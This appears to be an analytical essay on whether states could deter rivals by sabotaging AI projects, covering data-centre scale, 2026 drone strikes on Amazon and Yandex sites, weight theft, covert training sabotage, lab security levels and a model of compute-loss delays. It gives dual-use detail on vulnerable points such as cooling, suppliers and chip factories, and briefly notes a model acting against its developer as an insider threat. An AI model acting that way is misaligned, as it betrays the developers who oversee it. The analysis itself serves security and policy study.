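The table lists the five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026, all of them American. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The last column converts each site's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
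| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the table's ranking could easily be wrong. The trend toward larger sites is clearer. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

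These five sites have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents between them. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so large sites Epoch AI tracked in July had about 12 million, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, so the five largest sites have roughly a tenth of it, or a little less if the total has grown since. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the research institute's database, which draws on public information, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

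MAIM is about particular countries, so it matters how much of a country's compute these sites hold, though estimating that takes some guesswork. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. If the American share of all AI compute is similar, the five sites in the table hold around 15% of the country's total. The 86 sites would hold 59% if all of them were American, but some are abroad, so the true figure may be around half. These figures are very rough because they combine a 2025 sample with 2026 estimates.

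Epoch AI's database suggests that a rival would have to destroy dozens of sites across the continent to cut American AI compute in half. It lists 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. A rival that wanted to interrupt one training run might need to hit only one site, but it would have to know which one, because a large data centre can handle many jobs at once and not all of them are training.

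Ordinary cloud computing is more tightly clustered. TechRadar's *Northern Virginia still leads global data center capacity* cites Synergy Research Group figures showing that Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run. Loudoun County alone has about 250 data centres. An attack there would do enormous economic damage but would be a poor way to stop a particular AI project.

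### Iran's attacks on Amazon

After the United States and Israel bombed Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iran retaliated with drone and missile attacks on the Gulf states. On 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the authorities cut power to a cluster of the company's buildings. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected restoration to take at least a day, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report published by Zawya.

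On Monday, AWS said that drones had struck two of its facilities in the Emirates directly, and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The company reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from firefighting, and said recovery would be "prolonged". *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says that the drones Iran used in the Emirates were Shaheds, which fly into their targets and explode, and that it's unclear whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said Amazon was supporting the American military.

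Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood in one shouldn't affect the others. The zones have to be within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. This design works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several zones on the same night. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that drones struck two of the three Emirati zones. The third kept working, though the strikes indirectly affected some of its services.

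About a dozen core cloud services failed or were disrupted. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, although the bank did not directly blame Amazon. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) reports that people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis or order food. The effects stayed local, and AP contrasted them with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages around the world.

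The damage lasted longer than first estimated. Drones hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in April. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati availability zones (AZs). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said it was replacing the affected equipment and would give an update on restoration "in the coming months". According to Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, the company acknowledged that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

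This is the best evidence that a few drones can put a large data centre out of action for more than half a year, but it is weaker evidence of how long repairs take. Iran was still threatening Gulf data centres in October, and a company has little reason to hurry expensive new servers into a building that may be bombed again, so the delay reflects the danger of another attack as well as the original damage. A government racing for superintelligence would presumably accept more danger and spend more money than Amazon did in Bahrain.

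Amazon also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer could likewise restore its model weights elsewhere, but it would need enough spare chips there to carry on.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

Russia began an intense campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September. Its defence ministry said the data centres gave the Ukrainian armed forces fast internet connections and processed intelligence for them. From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware).

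One of these companies, the web host MiroHost, lost its Kyiv data centre entirely, but only about one customer in 20 was affected. Stokel-Walker reports that the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Hosting websites takes modest amounts of ordinary equipment, so reserving spare capacity abroad is affordable. An AI developer that wanted the same backup for a frontier training run would need a second giant data centre.

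Ukraine then retaliated by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops the language model YandexGPT. Drones hit its sites in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga the next day and Vladimir on 11 October. The Sasovo site caught fire and shut down. Yandex said several modules at Kaluga were "completely disabled", and it halted operations at Vladimir. According to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*, the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point said the drones used at Kaluga were its FP-1s, which are also one-way attack drones.

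Ukraine may not have been aiming at the servers in Sasovo. The data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies the defence industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the factory could have been the target. But strikes on three Yandex sites in four days are unlikely to be a coincidence. Without explicitly claiming the strikes, President Volodymyr Zelensky also said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and "we are responding", according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

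Sasovo and Vladimir housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which it used to train AI models. What happened to them matters more for MAIM than the loss of websites and payment services, but is much less clear. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* attributes the claim that all three were out of action to T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, and notes that Yandex declined to confirm it.

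T-invariant's explanation is plausible. The sites cooled their servers with outside air, so soot from the fires could have entered the racks and short-circuited servers that the drones had not hit. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) repeats T-invariant's estimate that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and replacing the chips could take years, because sanctions stop Russia from buying them openly. If this is right, limited damage led to the loss of a supercomputer because of the way it was cooled. A site with sealed liquid cooling would be less exposed to soot, but its pumps and heat exchangers would still need protection.

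On 14 October drones hit a data centre in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. Sberbank said that all its services were running normally. Martin describes the site as still under construction, and the supercomputer planned for it was not due to start work until 2027, so there may have been little to disrupt. Some Russian commentators instead took the continued service as proof that Sberbank's sites were better protected, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, another Reuters report.

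Yandex recovered much of its ordinary business fairly quickly. In November its cloud division said it had restored more than 97% of customers' data and could not recover the remaining 2.84%. It was also opening a new zone at an undisclosed site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The month without data was much shorter than the outage in Bahrain.

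The attacks also left Russia short of computing capacity. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) lists the internet company VK and the tax service among the other organisations whose facilities were affected in October, and cites industry sources who estimated that customers were already using nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources. Redundancy helps only while there is spare capacity. According to a person familiar with Yandex's systems, cited in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, losing one data centre need not be critical, but losing two causes serious problems and losing three could endanger the company's core services.

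The exchange continued in December. Russia's defence ministry said its drones had hit a data centre in Dnipro on the night of 2 December, and that the Ukrainian military had used the centre to process intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage was unknown when CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported the claim.

### How far the lesson travels

The strikes are fairly good evidence against one doubt about MAIM, because they show that a state can disable a data centre without exotic weapons. Attacking a data centre can also cost far less than building one. Epoch AI put the construction cost of Meta's Prometheus site at $18 billion. One-way attack drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a thousand of them at $50,000 each would cost $50 million, or about 0.3% of the cost of the site.

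However, no drone has yet hit a frontier AI project. Amazon's Gulf sites provided general cloud services. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, and its 63 MW Kaluga site has about a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Sberbank says Russian developers are only six to nine months behind their American and Chinese counterparts, which is hard to believe given the difference in hardware. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the lag is as much as three to five years.

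All these countries were also already at war, or next to one, so Iran and Ukraine did not have to decide whether a data centre was worth starting a war over. Ukraine hit the home territory of Russia, a nuclear power, several times in a week without provoking a nuclear response. This supports MAIM, but only to a limited extent, because Ukraine had been bombing Russian refineries and power stations for years before it attacked data centres. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Tennessee in peacetime would be the first strike between two countries that were not at war.

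A Chinese strike on an American data centre would also be much harder to carry out. Dubai is roughly 150 kilometres from the Iranian coast, and Kaluga and Sasovo are within a few hundred kilometres of Ukraine. Memphis is more than 10,000 kilometres from Beijing, far beyond the range of the drones used in 2026. China would need long-range missiles, bombers, or submarines and ships close enough to launch cruise missiles. An American radar operator could not tell whether a ballistic missile coming over the Arctic had a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so launching one would be extremely dangerous for both sides.

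The United States could attack China's data centres more easily than China could attack American ones. The data centres at Horinger are about 500 kilometres inland, but American bases in South Korea and Japan are within 3,000 kilometres of them, and American bombers can refuel in the air. China's air defences would inflict heavy losses on the attackers, and a large attack would be obvious.

Air defence is the hardest of these differences to assess, because governments do not publish which data centres their missiles protect. The Emirates had American-made interceptors, and drones still reached Amazon's data centres. But Iran was firing at many targets across the Gulf, and a battery guarding a single campus might do better. Centrum.cz reports that only two of Russia's six largest supercomputers were relatively safe from drones. Both were Sberbank machines at Skolkovo, which is inside Moscow's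 air-defence zone. This suggests that location and existing military priorities can protect a data centre even if its owner has done nothing.

The number of targets is hard to establish. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that put the number of data centres at 5,427 in the United States and 449 in China. But *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China in 2023, so the two sources must be using different definitions. Neither count is a good measure of AI capacity, since a single giant site can have more computing power than hundreds of small ones.

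Liang reports that only three of the 60 or so large AI sites that Epoch AI tracked in July were Chinese. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Inner Mongolia site at 81,000 H100 equivalents, so matching Colossus 2 would take 18 sites of that size. On the same rough assumptions as before, Colossus 2 has 4% or 5% of American AI compute, while Horinger has little more than 1% of China's. The United States would therefore lose a larger share of its computing power to each successful strike than China would, although American sites are farther from their likely attackers.

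An attacker doesn't need long-range missiles if it can launch from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. A foreign power could try something similar against the transformers and cooling units outside an American data centre, though it would need agents, vehicles and months of preparation inside the country.

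## Can an AI project be disabled by cyberattack or theft?

A state can attack a data centre without missiles or smuggled drones if its hackers or agents can get into the computers. They can then spy on the developer, copy the model's weights, secretly make the model worse, or stop the machines. These acts make up nearly all the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, but they affect deterrence in different ways, and spying and copying don't slow the target down.

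### Spying and stealing

A saboteur needs spying to know which training run to attack, and spying can also uncover a project that a rival has tried to hide, though it does no damage itself. Thiergart (2025) warns in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that stolen technical secrets also make later sabotage better informed. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry working out how to protect AI laboratories from the most capable states.

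A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, explains that the thief then needs only the model's basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. The thief can also remove the developer's safety restrictions. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

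Theft narrows the gap between two states' AI projects without stopping either project. The leader still has its model and keeps training the next one, so the thief has to steal again each time the leader improves. This may be enough for a government whose main fear is falling hopelessly behind. But theft doesn't reduce the other danger MAIM is meant to address, that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, and probably increases it, since two states now have the model.

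The option of theft may also weaken the threat of sabotage. Spies with good access to a laboratory would risk losing that access if they damaged anything, because the developer would start looking for them. Their government may therefore prefer to keep stealing the laboratory's work. A leader in AI that expects this has less reason to fear sabotage.

Theft is worth more to China than to the United States. The blogger multipliercg points out in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight. American spies would gain little by stealing files that anyone can download. If Washington wanted to hold China back, it would have to rely on sabotage.

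Algorithms are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much compute for the same result. Someone who told it the missing techniques would save it the extra compute, and might be able to explain them in a conversation.

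Model weights take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a building slows their theft. At no more than one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte file takes at least 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. RAND recommends that well-protected laboratories build such limits into their hardware, although the experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about whether the limits work and how much they interfere with work. The limits don't stop a researcher from revealing too much at a conference, or an employee from taking documents, as in Thiergart's example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs.

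### Spoiling a model in secret

The covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder could come from hackers or from insiders who tamper with a model's weights or training data. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A developer with a disappointing model will probably suspect its own engineers' choices before it suspects a foreign power. Thiergart thinks slow sabotage of this kind could waste enough resources to put a developer substantially behind.

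Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it can't deter anyone while it stays secret. A state decides whether to bid for dominance based on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. If a rival has secretly sabotaged its project, the state overestimates its chance of success and goes ahead. It then loses months without learning anything about what its rival will tolerate.

If the attacker revealed the operation to make its point, the developer would check its data, go back to an earlier copy of the model and close the gap that let the attacker in. A state that discloses how it gets into a laboratory will soon lose that access, whereas a nuclear state can announce that it has missile submarines without making them any less dangerous.

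Hendrycks and his co-authors write that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge". A state could try to satisfy this by advertising a general ability to break into laboratories while keeping the details secret. It might also reveal one weakness and hint that it knows of others. This is probably the best that anyone can do, and it would worry a sensible leader. But the leader cannot check the claim, and may believe that their engineers have already fixed whatever weaknesses the other state found. Such confidence is often misplaced, which makes the standoff more dangerous because the leader may go ahead and provoke an avoidable attack.

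There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an attack on a nuclear programme as their precedent, and in May 2025 Thiergart wrote that sabotage had only recently entered the discussion as a threat. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such sabotage has happened, because a successful attack might look like an ordinary failure, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. However, an attack that nobody has noticed cannot have led anyone to expect another.

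### Stopping the machines

An attack that shuts down a data centre's cooling or power is obvious, so it makes a better warning, but the outage may be short. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, cites an equipment fault that interrupted part of Amazon's cloud for five hours in 2021 and cost the company $34 million. A deliberate attacker would aim for a longer outage.

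Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training because hardware often fails. Suppose a developer saves a copy every six hours and a cyberattack shuts the site for three days. The run finishes a little over three days late. Delaying it by six months would take more than 50 such attacks, and the developer would be repairing weaknesses after each one. To cause a long delay, the attacker therefore has to break equipment that takes a long time to replace, which is much harder to do through a network than switching the equipment off.

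Attackers can reach an AI project through a supplier with poor security, even if the developer has secured its own software. Lee describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres, and finds that governments had set no separate cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to slow a rival's strategic programme with software, and the one that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. An early version was apparently active by late 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without raising suspicion,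 by keeping losses low enough and showing operators reassuring readings.

The heaviest losses came later. Inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, The Christian Science Monitor reported, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought the worm could have been responsible. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway, but Albright and his colleagues did not expect so many to fail so quickly.

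Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Warrick, in the Washington Post report *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, reports that United Nations cameras recorded workers dismantling centrifuges over six months and then hundreds of replacements arriving, even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. If 1,000 of the plant's 8,692 centrifuges were out of use for six months and the rest ran normally, the plant lost about three weeks' production. The loss may have been larger, because Iran also turned off many undamaged centrifuges (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011).

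The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the attack produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The article adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This growth shows that the programme survived, but not how much more uranium Iran would have enriched without the attack.

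Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical still. She calls the evidence that Stuxnet had any serious effect "circumstantial and inconclusive", and suggests that Tehran may even have benefited. According to Physics Today's summary of her argument, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed. After its discovery in 2010, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. By contrast, Albright and his colleagues called the effect "significant" in 2011 and said it had "rattled the Iranians", though they agreed that Iran had kept stockpiling uranium (Dawn, *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, 2011).

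All of them could be right about what Stuxnet did to the centrifuges and still disagree about its purpose. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that the attackers came to see the operation as a first field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and cared less about secrecy as it went on. If so, three weeks of lost production is a poor measure of their success. Lindsay now prefers to treat Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to the Hertie School, where he was due to speak.

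Barzashka's complaint about timing is more encouraging for MAIM. Iran was not about to build a bomb in 2009 or 2010, so delaying it then achieved little. If it had already begun making weapons-grade uranium, a cyberattack might have given other countries valuable time to act, she writes in a passage quoted in Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme*. An AI race might have a similar decisive moment. Thiergart suggests that if a rival sabotages a leading laboratory just as automated research takes off, the laboratory may never catch up. But a state that wants to strike at that moment has to gain access to the laboratory beforehand and keep it for months or years, while the developer keeps changing its software and replacing its chips.

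Lindsay raises a different problem for MAIM by arguing that cyberattacks are most attractive to states when deterrence is working, because a government that is afraid to start a war can still do some quiet damage. MAIM's escalation ladder treats a small act of sabotage as a sign that the attacker will do something worse if its rival carries on. On Lindsay's reading, the victim could reasonably conclude instead that the attacker chose a cyberattack because it was afraid to use bombs. He also found that the complexity of building a cyberweapon favours strong states over weak ones and makes defence more feasible than people generally assume. China and the United States are both strong enough that the first effect matters little, but more feasible defence is a problem for either of them as an attacker.

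### How well protected are the laboratories?

RAND's report defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably keep out. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
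| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The top two levels differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which they give their best people and most valuable secrets. A government that believed a rival was months from superintelligence would surely make that rival's laboratory one of those few targets, so SL5 is the level that matters for MAIM.

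In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible". In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, which don't publish their levels, and they may have improved since. But SL5 still looks distant. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier laboratories and government partners, concentrates on work that developers have to plan years in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware.

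A determined great power could therefore probably still get into most of the leading laboratories. It is hard to say how likely this is, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

These levels also measure protection against theft, and RAND left sabotage out of its study. Some defences, such as disconnecting a system from the internet or vetting staff, work against both. But a limit on outgoing data does not stop anyone from corrupting incoming data. Theft may be easier in that a thief needs to succeed only once, while a saboteur has to do lasting harm and may have to stay hidden throughout a training run.

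*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that developers keep weights away from terrorists and criminals, which requires about SL3, but its plan also needs rival states to be able to break in, which they probably couldn't do reliably at SL5. A developer that is improving its security as fast as it can will not stop short of SL5 to preserve strategic stability. In 2025, the SL5 Task Force aimed to make SL5, the highest level, available to American laboratories within three years. If it succeeds, the cyber part of MAIM could become unreliable from about 2028, possibly before anyone has built the kind of AI that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

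Better defences may not be enough to protect AI projects. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve AI security. The top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper says that the US government has not clearly committed to how it would respond to such attacks. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, but this recommendation is for the government and would not obviously bring the company business.

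### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI is changing how hard it is to break into computer systems, including those of the laboratories that make it. Gekker and colleagues say that AI speeds up the search for software flaws, lets attackers deceive many more people at once and leaves defenders less time to react. Programmers are also using AI to write code faster than anyone can review it, which adds new flaws. In spring 2025, Thiergart cited a researcher who had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Models have improved a great deal since then.

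AI can also give an attacker a new kind of insider. If AI agents write a laboratory's code and manage its machines, someone who subverts one may gain a trusted employee's access. Thiergart also wants laboratories to treat their own models as possible insider threats, but her reason is that a model might act against its developer without outside help.

A model that finds flaws for an attacker will also find them for the software's owner, who can read the source code and repair flaws before release. Each repair may also remove a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency was keeping to exploit later. Gekker and colleagues add that AI can review code and watch for suspicious activity at a speed and scale that human analysts can't sustain.

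Another reason to expect AI to help the defender in the case MAIM describes is that the target is by assumption the state with the best AI. Its laboratory can use a new model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has an equivalent. With a six-month lead, it could spend six months repairing flaws that its rival's models can't yet find. A bigger lead would give the rival a stronger motive for sabotage but make cyberattack less effective, leaving physical attack as the alternative.

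Repairing flaws is often slower than finding them, though that argument assumes that finding them is the hard part. Gekker and colleagues observe that even where a fix exists, cost, distribution and a shortage of capable staff can delay its adoption. According to RAND, the criminals who broke into the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

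Partial repairs may not help much either. If a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 20% chance of finding each, then repairing 90 of them still leaves an 89% chance that the attacker finds at least one of the other ten. Repairing 99 reduces the chance to 20%. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, and a good defence has several layers, but defenders probably still gain little from AI until they have repaired nearly every flaw, and then they gain a lot. A wealthy laboratory with a small, isolated system might manage this, though its power and cooling suppliers will probably take longer.

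AI is less useful against insiders, because better code doesn't stop an employee who already has access. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and many experts regarded insiders as one of the most serious risks.

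## How long would destroying computing power delay a rival?

Hackers who switch off a data centre usually delay its owner by days. Destroying the chips should cause a longer delay, because the owner has to buy new ones and find somewhere to run them. But when a country is adding computing power very quickly, its current chips are a small part of what it will have in three years, so even a devastating attack may cause a shorter delay than expected.

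A researcher whom Delaney mentored has tried to estimate the delay by simulating strikes on American and Chinese AI compute. The simulations gave a rough range of one to five years, depending on what the attacker destroys and when. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed the rival by more than three years. The researcher concludes that strikes on compute can slow a determined state but can't stop it. Khoja and Abecassis, who have argued on different sides of the MAIM debate, gave feedback on the work. The code is public, so critics can change the assumptions.

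### What goes into the strike model

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its effective compute doubles without any new chips. The researcher expects new hardware to multiply effective compute by at most a thousand by 2030, and better algorithms to supply the rest of the growth.

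The simulation starts from the effective compute that might be needed to reach two milestones taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and the second is superintelligence. The researcher then projects each country's chips, using a published forecast of global compute and Epoch AI's data on where the chips are. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strike, because the researcher assumes that Washington will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

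Compute also affects how fast algorithms improve, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments and more automated researchers. The researcher also takes this relationship from the AI Futures Project. Finally, the researcher removes some of the chips, reruns the projection and sees how much later the milestones arrive.

| Size of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
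| Minimal | Either 50–90% of a country's compute, or the factories that supply its chips | Data centres alone: very little delay. Factories alone: a peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | A similar peak delay that fades more slowly |
| Maximal | Data centres and factories, then 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

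Nobody can check these results against history, and some of the inputs are changing quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coders. Three months after the group published its model of AI progress, it reported that he had moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid 2028. That shift of about a year and a half is as long as some of the delays the strike model estimates. The differences between kinds of attack are therefore more informative than the estimated number of years.

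### Why the losses wash out

Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every T months. An attacker destroys 90% of it in one night, and the country goes on adding chips exactly as planned. If the stock before the attack counts as 1, the stock t months later is

2^(t/T) − 0.9

The country is back to its old stock when 2^(t/T) reaches 1.9, which takes about 0.93T. After three doubling times, it has 7.1 times its old stock instead of the planned 8, which puts it only about 0.17T behind its original schedule. The next table uses a doubling time of 12 months.

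| Months after the attack | Planned stock | Actual stock | Months behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 24 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 36 | 8 | 7.1 | 2 |

The country recovers quickly because the attack destroys only the chips already installed. When total computing power doubles every year, the chips added next year match the power of all those installed so far.

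What the attacker really wants to postpone is a milestone. If the country would have had enough chips for it s months after the attack, the delay is

T × log₂(1 + 0.9 / 2^(s/T))

With the same 12-month doubling time, destroying 90% of a country's compute delays a milestone that was due immediately by 11 months, one due in a year by a little over six, and one due in three years by less than two. Even destroying every chip in the country could not cause a delay longer than one doubling time. When estimating MAIM's chances, Delaney assumed sabotage that delayed the United States by at least six months. In this example, destroying 90% of American compute a year before the milestone only just achieves that, and destroying half of it causes a delay of less than four months.

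This arithmetic leaves out the research the country can't do while it is short of chips. Fewer experiments mean slower progress in algorithms, and the project has to make up that work later. In the strike model, which includes this effect, attacks on data centres alone still hardly change the timeline. To delay the country by years, the attacker has to stop the new chips from arriving.

### Attacking the chip factories

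According to the strike model, at most ten factories produce the most advanced AI chips, including the plants that package finished chips with their memory. Destroying them would probably cut new compute by more than 90% for years, even if the companies that make the memory and the chipmaking machinery were not hit.

Replacing this capacity would be slow. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD's finding that making semiconductors can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Production can stop if a single input is missing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, adds that specialists make some critical components at a single location. Sytsma's figures show that a new factory takes years to build even when its suppliers are not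 under attack.

The factories might stop without being bombed. Mark Liu, then chair of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, said that its plants would not be operable if China invaded. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the claim is plausible because the factories need many foreign inputs.

Suppose an attack stops all new chips for two years, and production then resumes where it left off. If algorithms did not improve in the meantime, every milestone that needed chips not yet installed would come two years later. By comparison, a single attack on data centres could cause a delay of at most one year with a 12-month doubling time. But if the country already had enough chips for a milestone, stopping new chips would not delay it.

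The advantage of attacking chip factories fades as superintelligence gets closer. An early attack does the most damage, but at that stage governments have little evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time powerful models provide convincing evidence, the leader may have most of the chips it needs, so an attacker that waits until then has to hit the data centres as well.

Attacking both the installed chips and chip production restores some of the effect, because the installed chips no longer protect the project from a shortage of new ones. If the attacker destroys 90% of the installed chips and stops production for two years, the country spends those two years with a tenth of its old compute, then needs another 11 months of normal building to recover.

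An attacker could gain even more by continuing to destroy chips as they arrive. If it destroyed 90% of the existing compute and then 90% of all new compute, the rival would always have a tenth of its planned stock. If that planned stock doubled every 12 months, the rival would stay 40 months behind schedule. If damage to the factories had also cut production by 90%, only about one in a hundred of the planned new chips would be made and survive. A sustained campaign comes closest to denying the rival computing power, but it would require bombing another great power every month for years.

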